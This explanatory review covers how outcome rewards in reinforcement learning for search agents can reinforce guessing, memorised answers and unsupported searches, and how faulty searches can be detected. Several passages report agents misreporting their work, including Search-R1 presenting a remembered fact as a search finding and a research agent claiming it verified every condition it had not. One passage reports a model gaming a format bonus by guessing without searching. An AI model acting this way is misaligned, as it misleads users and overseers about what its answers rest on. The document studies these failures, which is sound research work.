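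Search agents write out their reasoning, which makes direct associations less important. When GPT-4o could write down the intermediate step, its score on the filtered questions rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. This suggests that an agent that knows both facts can nearly always combine them. Removing direct associations from a training set would therefore do little to stop it from answering from memory.

### Guessing

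Guessing is easiest when a question has only two possible answers. If half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that answers "yes" with probability g, whatever the question, is right with probability

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½

The same holds for an either/or question, such as which of two people was born first, if each option is equally likely to be correct.

About 5% or 6% of HotpotQA questions have a yes/no answer. Yang and colleagues found 6 in a sample of 100, and *KGCaRe* (2026) found 25 in a sample of 500. Comparison questions make up 19% of the training set (17,456 of 90,564). Most comparison questions without a yes/no answer are either/or questions, which make up about 14% of the set.

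2WikiMultihopQA has many more questions with only two possible answers. Ho and colleagues report that 31.2% of its answers are yes or no, in equal numbers. About 51% of its questions compare two things, either directly or after an extra hop (for example, which of two films has the older director). Subtracting the yes/no questions leaves about 20% that are either/or questions.

| Dataset | Yes/no | Either/or | Score from guessing on these questions alone |
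|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5–6% | about 14% | about 10% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31% | about 20% | about 25% |

A model that knew nothing could thus score about 25% on 2WikiMultihopQA by tossing a coin on half of the questions and getting the rest wrong. The untrained Qwen2.5 models scored 25.0% and 24.4%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 23.1%. Guessing may score a few points lower on the questions used for testing, because direct comparisons make up 30% of the whole dataset but only 23.5% of the sample in *Hi-Q*. These closed-book scores are still weak evidence that the models remember the facts.

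Some of the improvement from training may also be due to guessing. Fan and colleagues' Llama model scored 8.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA before training, far below what flipping a coin between two options would score, so it can't have been choosing one of the two every time. Part of its rise to 35.2% may have come from learning to always choose one of them.

MuSiQue's questions are chains of single-hop questions rather than comparisons, so guessing between two options is of little use. This and the longer chains probably help to explain why its closed-book scores are so much lower.

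Training gives a model several guesses at each question. If each guess is right with probability p and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in eight guesses is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Example | Chance per guess | Chance of at least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced yes/no question | 0.5 | 99.6% |
| One of 20 equally likely countries | 0.05 | 33.7% |
| A year in a known century | 0.01 | 7.7% |

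A model's attempts at a question aren't independent, because it tends to repeat the same guess. If it answers "yes" all eight times, every attempt is right on half of a balanced set of yes/no questions and wrong on the other half. The chance of at least one right answer is then 50%, instead of 99.6% for independent guesses.

With enough attempts, a model can guess even very unlikely answers. Fan and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model 1,024 closed-book attempts at each Bamboogle question, and it got 87.2% of the questions right at least once. This doesn't show that the model knew 87.2% of the answers, because an answer with a probability of only 0.001 per attempt has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 independent attempts. When the team scored only the model's most frequent answer to each question, extra attempts barely improved the score.

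### Memory during a search

After training, the 7B model answered 24.2% of HotpotQA correctly without search and 43.3% with it. The two sets of questions may overlap heavily or not at all, since the figures add up to less than 100%. Even where both versions were right, the one with search may have searched properly and read all the evidence it needed.

Agents also often fail to give answers they could have given from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the models search what was left. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. If they had fallen back on memory when the search failed, they would have kept most of the 26.1%.

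*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) reports a similar result when the correct answer was put into the conversation before the search, as a tentative guess. With this hint, Qwen3.5 answered 46% of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, up from 29% without it, and Nemotron answered 34%, up from 13%. Both models still failed to give the correct answer for more than half of the questions, although the hint contained it every time. An answer in memory may have even less influence than one written into the conversation.

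A low closed-book score can also be misleading, because a model must know every fact in the chain to answer from memory but can benefit from knowing just one when it has a search engine. Suppose a model knows that the bonobo was once called the "pygmy chimpanzee" but has never come across the Lomako reserve. It will probably fail the question closed-book. With search, it can look up the reserve, read that it protects bonobos, and supply the former name from memory. It then answers correctly after one hop instead of two, but the search is faulty because nothing it retrieved gives the former name.

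Cases where a model knows only one of the two facts could be common. If it knows each fact independently with probability 0.4, it knows both for 16% of questions and exactly one for 48%, three times as many. The untrained 7B model scored 3.1% on MuSiQue. If all the questions had two hops, that score would correspond to knowing each fact with probability 0.18 and exactly one of the two for 29% of questions. The true share could be higher, since some MuSiQue questions have three or four hops, or lower, since a model that knows one fact about a topic is more likely to know the next.

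*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) measures partial recall directly. A strong model couldn't answer any of its 200 questions from memory. In one, the agent must find the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer, and the intended route goes through Cornes's brother, the brother's stepmother and the stepmother's husband. If an agent skips a page on the route, the researchers ask the model for the missing fact separately, for example "Kane Cornes has brother ___?". An agent that reads about the brother and correctly remembers the rest of the family gets credit for an efficient search. This scoring is reasonable for measuring what an agent can do, but in training it would reward the agent for not checking the last steps.

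Strong models seem to do this often. When GPT-5 wrote the follow-up queries in *Hi-Q*, it frequently supplied bridge entities it had never retrieved. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests, more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result, and some of it was presumably guesswork. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searching for candidates that came from memory or loosely related documents. When a candidate didn't fit, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the clues in the question, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to keep searching for it.

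## How does a faulty search come to be rewarded?

An outcome reward reinforces whichever way of searching produces correct answers most often, even if the evidence doesn't support them. If guessing gets a question right more often than searching properly does, training makes guessing more common. This can happen when the agent already knows the answer, when the search engine can't find the evidence, or when the answer key marks good answers wrong. In one training run on 9,000 questions, about one question in ten influenced the agent even though the search engine lacked documents marked as needed for the answer.

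### From scores to advantages

The number that GRPO uses to reinforce an attempt (if positive) or suppress it (if negative) is called its advantage. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / d

where m is the group's mean reward and d is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. With exact match, every reward is 0 or 1, so m is the share of correct answers and d = √(m(1 − m)). As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, the advantage can then take only two values:

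- for a correct answer, √((1 − m)/m)
- for a wrong answer, −√(m/(1 − m))

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the Lomako question. In four, it searches soundly by looking up the reserve and then the bonobo. Two of these end in "pygmy chimpanzee" and two in "dwarf chimpanzee", which fails exact match. In the other four, the agent runs one vague search about Congolese wildlife and guesses. Three of the guesses are "pygmy chimpanzee" and one is wrong. Five of the eight answers match the key, so m = 0.625 and d ≈ 0.484. Each matching answer gets +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29.

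| Kind of attempt | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound search | 2 × 0.77 | 2 × −1.29 | −1.03 |
| Guess | 3 × 0.77 | 1 × −1.29 | +1.03 |

On this question, training makes sound searching less likely and guessing more likely.

The same sum works for any kind of attempt. If n attempts in the group are of one kind and a share s of them are correct, their advantages add up to

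n·s·(1 − m)/d − n·(1 − s)·m/d = n(s − m)/d

The sign depends only on whether s is larger than m. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut whenever its success rate exceeds the group's average, regardless of what the agent read. The sum is only a guide to how the agent will change, because different kinds of attempt share text. For example, a sound search and a careless one may open with the same query, and training then pushes the probability of that query both up and down.

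If a group contains only two kinds of attempt, the more successful kind gains and the other loses. With three kinds, a shortcut can gain even though it is less reliable than sound searching. Suppose two sound searches are both right, two of three guesses are right, and three attempts fail because the agent wrote its queries in the wrong format. Then m and d are both 0.5, and the sums are +2 for sound searching, +1 for guessing and −3 for the malformed attempts. Guessing gains only because the malformed attempts did worse. This is most likely early in training, when many attempts fail for trivial reasons.

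Luck also matters in such small groups. If sound searches succeed 75% of the time and guesses 50%, guesses will do better in about 13% of groups with four attempts of each kind. Over many questions, though, sound searches do better. Training will shift lastingly toward guessing only if guesses are correct more often than the rest of the group on average, or at least on many of the questions.

### Groups that teach nothing

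If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. A question that the agent always answers correctly from memory therefore neither reinforces nor discourages answering from memory.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0/1 rewards, the strength of a group's effect on the model is proportional to d. It is zero when all the attempts agree and greatest when half are right. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all agree with probability

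pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that eight attempts are unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9, and 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | d |
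|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single correct answer among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, more than three times what each correct answer got in the Lomako example. That is appropriate if the agent found evidence that was hard to find, but a lucky guess gets the same advantage, and many correct answers to hard questions are probably lucky. In experiments with multiple-choice questions, *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) found that unsolvable questions encouraged correct answers with wrong reasoning.

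Common variants of GRPO don't remove the problem. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and DAPO discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Both still reinforce a shortcut that succeeds more often than the group average. PPO has the same weakness, since it reinforces a shortcut that succeeds more often than its value model predicts.

### The case for outcome rewards

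The same mathematics can support a more optimistic conclusion, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set out as a theorem. They divide attempts into those with correct reasoning, which lead to the right answer with probability α, and those with incorrect reasoning, which do so with probability β. If a share p of attempts have correct reasoning and the group is large, the expected advantages are

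- for correct reasoning, (1 − p)(α − β)/d
- for incorrect reasoning, −p(α − β)/d

So if α is greater than β, training reinforces correct reasoning without checking it. Wen and colleagues call the condition α > β "logical coherence" and expect it to hold because language models learn strong logical habits during pretraining.

Their evidence comes from mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by outcome rewards on math problems, and had another language model check the reasoning several times. On two recent sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model often reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. When only answers with correct reasoning counted, the trained model stayed ahead even when both had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In their own training run, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning began to rise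 within the first few steps.

After 180 steps of the same run, the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed. This is expected from the formula, because flawed reasoning carries no penalty once every attempt at a question reaches the right answer.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right and β should be small. The answers to multi-hop questions are often much easier to reach by a shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may fail when a model's biases happen to produce the right answer, and that training could then reinforce wrong reasoning.

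Other studies of reasoning without search give mixed results. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that outcome rewards made the steps in solutions to school math problems more consistent with each other, especially where the final answer became correct. It also cautions that consistent steps can still be wrong. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with a reward for correct answers made small models' reasoning less faithful.

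Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and math task. They measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the model still favored the same answer. This dependence fell in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, which became harder in 17 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better. In Wen and colleagues' terms, α and β were probably close together on those tasks, so improving the reasoning would have earned the model little extra reward.

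### Does the condition hold for search?

Applying the theorem to search agents requires deciding which attempts count as sound. To predict what training will reinforce, we need to count every attempt that tries to look up each fact, including those that fail, and compare these with attempts that take a shortcut. An agent can only try to complete a search. It may write good queries for both the Lomako reserve and the bonobo and still fail because the search engine returns the wrong passages. If we counted only completed searches, where the agent has read all the evidence for its answer, α would be close to 1 and the condition would nearly always hold.

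On hard questions, agents that find the evidence are far more likely to answer correctly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on 830 questions. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved the gold evidence and others didn't. The agents that retrieved it answered those questions correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Because agents were so rarely right without the evidence, an outcome reward should favor finding it. However, these figures compare different agents and count only successful retrieval, so they don't show how often trying to find the evidence would have led to a correct answer.

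*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied agents trained with an exact-match reward on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. It counted a trajectory as deficient if the agent didn't search, repeated a query, or wrote an invalid one. For a 3-billion-parameter agent, 19.78% of deficient trajectories ended in a correct answer, compared with 52.04% of the others. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 17.4% and 56.90%.

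These gaps seem to support Wen and colleagues, but 23.36% of the smaller agent's trajectories were still deficient after training. If deficient attempts did that much worse than other attempts at the same question, GRPO should have made them rare. A likely explanation is that the figures pool all questions, and an agent tends to repeat itself on questions where it is failing anyway. When every attempt at such a question fails, the group provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues' other category also includes more than sound searches, since it covers any search without one of the listed defects.

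### Questions the model has memorized

Giving a model passages can make it miss questions that it answers correctly without them. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested this by adding passages to questions that models had already answered correctly. Exact match for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 48.8% with ordinary search results, and to 58.4% with ideal ones.

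On questions like these, β can be greater than α. Suppose four attempts answer from memory and are all correct, while four attempts search and only two are correct. The group's mean reward is 0.75, and the summed advantages are +2.31 for memory and −2.31 for searching. Training would make the agent less likely to search for evidence.

The test probably exaggerates how often this happens in training. The models hadn't been trained to search, and that training can teach a model to ignore distracting passages. Exact-match scoring may also have rejected correct answers that followed a passage's wording. Some models are also less prone to the effect. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measured it on scientific multi-hop questions and found a low rate in at least one case. The paper suggests that an irrelevant result early in a search can lead a model to abandon a correct first idea.

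In the small-model study, the 7-billion-parameter model could answer only 18.5% of the questions from memory. On the rest, ordinary search results raised its score by 8 points, so an outcome reward would favor reading them. An agent trained on both kinds of question might learn to search only when it lacks a fact. This would be efficient, and Jin and colleagues' prompt allows it. But the agent would then answer familiar questions without retrieved evidence, and the reward would not train it to notice when its memory was out of date.

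### Yes/no questions

A guess at a balanced yes/no question is right half of the time. Whether an attempt to search does better depends on what the agent does when the search fails. Let q be the probability that it finds the evidence for both facts. If it guesses whenever it doesn't, its chance of a correct answer is

q + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½q

An agent that falls back on guessing when its search fails has a more than ½ chance of being right for any q above 0, so Wen and colleagues' condition holds. If the agent instead runs out of turns or declines to answer, its chance is only q, and guessing from the start is better if q is below ½. With q = 0.4, for instance, an agent that falls back on guessing is right 70% of the time, compared with 40% for one that gives up.

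So an outcome reward can encourage an agent to search and also teach it to guess when the search fails. In the example with q = 0.4, three of every seven correct answers are guesses made after a failed search, and they earn the same reward as the other four.

The practical effect of yes/no questions on HotpotQA seems to be small. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports 5,481 yes/no questions among 90,447 HotpotQA training questions, about 6%. The team retrained a 3-billion-parameter model without them, and after 100 steps its score on HotpotQA and Natural Questions was about 0.7 points higher. Scores on five other datasets barely changed. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Yes/no questions were also only 3% of the training mix, because it included Natural Questions. The effect could be larger on 2WikiMultihopQA, where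 yes/no questions are much more common.

### Why the agent learns not to abstain

An agent that can't find the evidence could say so, but exact match gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Under GRPO, abstaining is never scored as correct, so its advantage is negative whenever another attempt in the group is right. A guess with even a small chance of being right does better on average.

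Yang, Zeng and Li (*EchoSpec*, 2026) measured how quickly this affects an agent. They deleted the evidence for a set of test questions and told the model it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. In three runs of Search-R1 training, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. On seven ordinary question-answering datasets, the published Search-R1 model also abstained less often than the model it was trained from, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

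The untrained model was not especially good at deciding when to abstain. All the models in the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Training seems to have removed general caution rather than an accurate sense of which searches had failed.

The same team tested whether agents stop at the first passage that states an answer. They added eight passages repeating a false claim to the search engine's documents and left the true evidence in place. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.91, and it switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Its untrained counterpart switched on 61%, so most of this weakness existed before training. The reward did not correct it, because the first passage that states an answer is usually right in ordinary training documents.

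Small additions to the reward can further encourage guessing. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes the training of an open language model whose reward initially included a bonus for answering in the right format. The model learned to get the bonus by guessing without using its search tools, and the developers removed the bonus.

### Good steps in failed attempts

GRPO usually gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, so it can reward bad steps and penalize good ones. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PiCA* that a correct final answer can bring credit to redundant queries and wrong intermediate answers. If an agent wrongly concludes that Lomako protects gorillas but then guesses the correct answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", training also reinforces the mistake about gorillas.

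Conversely, training penalizes a good query if the attempt goes wrong later. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how often this happens. They treated a search step as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also turned up in a successful attempt at the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the intermediate steps that Qwen2.5-7B was penalized for were likely correct. The problem was more common in early steps, which leave more chances for a later mistake.

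The measure may count some bad steps as correct. If a successful attempt was a lucky guess after an irrelevant search, the irrelevant documents it retrieved could make the same search look correct in a failed attempt. Even so, the finding helps explain why training can favor a shortcut over sound searching. A two-hop search has more places to fail than a guess, and when it fails, training penalizes the sound steps too. For the Lomako question, an agent that looks up the reserve correctly but then misreads the bonobo passage becomes less likely to look up the reserve next time.

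### Training without the evidence

The most direct evidence from search-agent training is an experiment by Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They were comparing a plain outcome reward with three methods that also credit individual steps. Like many other researchers, they used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the search engine, but they found that it was missing 295,331 of the gold passages in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

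The training set had 9,000 questions drawn at random from the three datasets. For 3,321 of these, or 37%, the agent couldn't retrieve the gold evidence. If the agent failed every attempt at such a question, all the attempts would get the same reward and the question wouldn't change the model. The team examined how Qwen3-8B behaved when trained on these questions with the Search-R1 method and eight attempts per question.

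| Result of the eight attempts | Questions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1,624 | None |
| Some right, some wrong | 866 | Reinforces the attempts that were right |
| All right | 831 | None |

The agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, although its prompt told it to base answers strictly on what it retrieved. The 866 questions with mixed results make up almost 10% of the training set. The three other methods had 890, 698 and 859 such questions, so the problem isn't specific to plain outcome rewards.

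Zhao and colleagues then added the missing passages to the collection and trained new agents. They also trained agents on only the 5,679 questions whose evidence was all in the 2018 collection. The table gives average exact-match percentages over five datasets, with every agent tested on the completed collection. The middle column has ranges because the team trained on the 5,679 questions with both collections.

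| Training method | All questions, 2018 collection | Unanswerable questions removed | All questions, completed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

Completing the collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Once the unanswerable questions were gone, the choice of training collection changed scores by at most about one point. This is good evidence that the missing passages caused the original difference.

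Rewards for faulty searches may explain only part of the 5.8 points that the Search-R1 agent lost. Removing the unanswerable questions raised its score by between 2.1 and 2.4 points, even though it had 37% fewer questions to learn from. The remaining 3.4 to 3.7 points came from learning from those questions once their evidence was available. The first gain is the better estimate of the harm that the unanswerable questions did, but it is still rough because single training runs can differ a lot. In another of the team's experiments, changing the batch size from 32 to 64 moved a Search-R1 agent based on Qwen2.5 from 39.6% to 44.9%, and larger batches showed no consistent trend. But all four methods did better without the unanswerable questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

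Familiarity with the test collection doesn't fully explain why agents trained on the completed collection did better. When Zhao and colleagues tested on the 2018 collection instead, the Search-R1 agent trained on the completed collection still outscored its counterpart, 39.9% to 36.2%. GiGPO and IGPO agents also did better when trained on the completed collection, but Tree-GRPO scored about the same either way.

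Three of the four agents searched less after training on the 2018 collection, which lacks some of the evidence, than after training on the completed one. IGPO, for example, averaged 1.67 searches per question after the first and 2.99 after the second. We might expect this if training on missing evidence taught agents to rely on guesses or memory. But the Search-R1 agent searched more, with 2.23 searches against 1.72, and the number of searches is a poor guide to their quality. In the comparison of agents on 830 hard questions, where agents disagreed, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that didn't.

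### Where the unexpected right answers came from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 866 mixed results may largely reflect memory. There are at least three other possibilities.

The agent may have found the answer in a passage that isn't marked as gold. HotpotQA's question writers saw only the opening paragraphs of articles, but the 2018 collection contains full articles, split into about 21 million passages. If the opening of the bonobo article were missing, a page on Congolese wildlife might still mention that bonobos used to be called "pygmy chimpanzees". An agent that read this page and the one about the reserve would have searched soundly and deserved its reward.

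If only one gold passage was missing, the agent may also have used the other passage and filled the gap from memory, or taken one of the single-passage shortcuts common in HotpotQA. These searches would be faulty unless the passages it read established the answer.

Guessing between two options could account for many of the mixed results too. The missing passages seem to affect 2WikiMultihopQA most. When the Search-R1 agent trained on the completed collection searched the 2018 one instead, its score fell from 70.6% to 46.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 57.9% to 50.8% on HotpotQA and from 27.0% to 21.5% on MuSiQue. About half of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA have only two possible answers, and eight guesses at such a question can easily include both right and wrong answers. A breakdown by question type might well show that many of the 866 were guesses rather than memories.

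Removing the 866 raised scores by 1.4 to 4.2 points across the four methods. If most of them had been sound searches that used other passages, removing them should not have improved the agents. The gain suggests that a good part of the reward went to faulty searches, whether the answers came from memory or from guessing. The 866 also don't include any faulty searches on the other 5,679 questions, where the evidence was available but the agent may not have read it.

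## How can one tell whether a correct answer was found by the search?

The strongest test is to take the evidence away and see whether the agent still answers correctly. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran ran this test on 300 HotpotQA questions for *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026). Search-R1's accuracy fell from 40% to 3%, so nearly all of its correct answers depended on what it had retrieved. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 58% to 41%, so it could probably have answered many of the questions without searching.

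Weaker tests do not alter the evidence. A person or a program can read the trajectory, or check whether the retrieved text supports each of the agent's claims. These tests can help locate where a search went wrong, but they do not show what the agent would have answered without the evidence.

The two approaches can give different results for the same trajectory. Suppose an agent remembers that Lomako protects bonobos and that their former name was "pygmy chimpanzee", but looks up both facts before answering. The search is sound because the retrieved passages establish the answer, but the agent would have given the same answer without them.

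### Reading the trajectory

A quick check is whether the answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. If it doesn't, the agent probably remembered or guessed it. But the search may be faulty even when the answer does appear. In the lucky guess on the Lomako question, for example, the results contain the answer, but nothing in them connects it with the reserve. The check also doesn't work for yes/no questions.

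If the answer appears in the agent's reasoning or queries before any search result mentions it, it probably came from memory. When Chandradevan and colleagues hid the evidence, their software also removed any leftover passage that contained the answer. This was necessary in 27–36% of the Claude models' searches, but in only 18–24% of searches by Qwen models and Search-R1. The team attributes this to Claude often searching for an answer it already suspects. Such a search isn't a shortcut if the agent then finds good evidence for that answer.

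A list of retrieved pages can also mislead, because an agent may never open a page that appears in its results. Pagadala and colleagues tested this by giving agents a wrong answer as a tentative guess before they searched. Qwen3.5 then gave that answer to 10% of the questions, up from 2% without the hint, and Nemotron to 21%, up from 3%. In eight of the ten cases where Qwen3.5 adopted the hint, the gold page was among its search results, but it opened the page in only three. Nemotron retrieved the gold page in none of its 21 cases. Across all the runs, the hint did not clearly change which pages were retrieved, so it would have been hard to tell from the list alone where these answers came from.

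The agent's own account can be false as well as incomplete. In a second experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues made the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Search-R1 nearly always answered anyway. In 72% of the cases where its answer was wrong, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. After four such messages in a row, it wrote that it had "found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". This is true in *Hamlet*, so the model had probably remembered the fact and described it as a search result. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought this step was sound.

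An agent can also get correct results without doing any research if it finds leaked benchmark answers online.

### Checking each step

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three measures of faithfulness, which is how well each part of a trajectory follows from what came before:

- **Think-search:** the query follows from a gap that the agent's reasoning has just identified. For example, the agent writes that it needs to know which animal lives at Lomako and then searches for the reserve.
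- **Information-think:** the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results. It fails if the agent ignores or contradicts them, or adds claims they don't support.
- **Think-answer:** the final answer follows from the agent's last piece of reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For think-answer, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. The table gives percentages on HotpotQA for 7-billion-parameter agents trained with outcome rewards. ReSearch is similar to Search-R1, and DeSA's developers trained searching and answering separately.

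| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Search-R1 used the retrieved text properly in 56% of the judged steps. The four agents' exact-match scores are within three points of each other, but their information-think scores range from 16% to 59%, so an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how it uses what it reads.

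The difference can be large, as it was for the version of Search-R1 with a format reward. This model often issued another query without discussing the search results. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so its last piece of reasoning rarely contained the answer.

The information-think scores seem fairly reliable. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to make the same judgment, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 84.7% of Search-R1's HotpotQA steps. Judges who accepted steps at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 51%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. The two judges aren't fully independent, because the smaller model was trained on an earlier Claude model's labels. One author also labeled 100 examples by hand, and agreed with the smaller model on 91 and with the earlier Claude model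 on 85.

The other two measures depend more on the scoring method. For think-search, Claude agreed 83.1% of the time with a model that detects whether one text implies another, but kappa was only 0.13. The team attributes the low kappa to most queries passing. However, the published pass rates and agreement would normally give a kappa of about 0.49, so the figures may not all be averages of the same kind. For think-answer, the program accepted 77.4% of Search-R1's answers and the implication model accepted 46.1%. The team preferred the program because the implication model often rejected good answers that were only a few words long.

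The same paper reports Search-R1's information-think score on HotpotQA as 56.4% in one comparison and 61.4% in another, so differences of a few points mean little. The second comparison also reports scores of 76.2% on Natural Questions, 44.2% on MuSiQue and 34.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

These percentages cover steps from all trajectories, including those that ended in a wrong answer, so they don't measure how many correct answers came from faulty searches. An unfaithful step also doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut. An agent that reads a passage and writes its next query without comment is counted as ignoring the evidence, but it may still find passages that establish its answer. It may also add a detail from memory that the answer doesn't need, as Search-R1 perhaps did when it gave Jed Hoyer's exact birth date.

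A trajectory can also pass all three checks and still be a shortcut. In the single-passage match on the Lomako question, the agent decides to look for Congolese animals with a former name. It reads the bonobo passage, notes the name "pygmy chimpanzee" and gives that as its answer. Each step follows from the one before, but no step connects the bonobo with the reserve. A checker has to compare the whole search with the question to notice this.

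### Following claims to the answer

One way to tell is to trace each claim from where the agent first makes it to where it affects the answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and colleagues who counted deficient trajectories) labeled 2,790 trajectories this way in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent programs on 465 hard research tasks. They split each trajectory into stretches with a single purpose, such as finding a source or comparing candidates.

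Language models flagged stretches of the search that might contain errors, and human experts made the final decisions. A stretch counted as an error if the agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected how it reached the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count.

Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one error, compared with 97.3% of those that failed. Given 1,890 trajectories with errors overall, that works out to roughly 500 of the 1,365 successful ones.

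In one of these, the task was to name an essay about a 19th-century conflict. One clue was that the essay's author later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad within two years. The main agent handed the search to a helper agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given seven such talks. The trajectory doesn't show any searches that led to this report, and several of the listed talks aren't clearly about the siege. The main agent still wrote that it had verified every condition, and it correctly named the essay, which was about the Crimean War.

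The share of correct answers with faulty searches could be lower than 36.9%, because an agent can overstate one check and still have enough evidence for its answer. It could be higher if the experts missed errors. They could see the correct answer, which may have made them more lenient toward trajectories that reached it.

Errors were much more common when the agents drew conclusions than when they searched. The experts marked as errors 2.9% of the stretches in which an agent retrieved information, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. Someone who reads only the queries will therefore miss many of the errors.

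Language models did poorly when Wang and colleagues simply asked them to find the errors. On 1,000 trajectories that all contained errors, four models scored between 22% and 34% F1, here a measure of how well the stretches they flagged matched the experts' choices. Their scores rose to between 48% and 55% with a procedure that lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each one and traces where the agent used it. Even then, the models identified the earliest error in only 20–24% of the trajectories.

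Many of the models given a simple prompt found no errors in the Crimean War trajectory. The team suggests that the correct final answer influenced these models, although the models didn't have the answer key.

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software to turn trajectories into graphs. Each query is a point, and an arrow from it shows that its results helped form a later query or the answer. Another point stands for prior knowledge, with arrows to anything that neither the question nor the search results can explain. In a sound Lomako search, an arrow runs from the query about the reserve to the query about the bonobo, and another from there to the answer. If the agent supplies the former name from memory, the arrow to the answer comes from prior knowledge instead.

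The team compared the software's graphs with 100 that people had drawn. The arrows matched with an F1 of 86% overall and 76% for arrows from prior knowledge, so the software is less reliable on the arrows that would show an answer came from memory.

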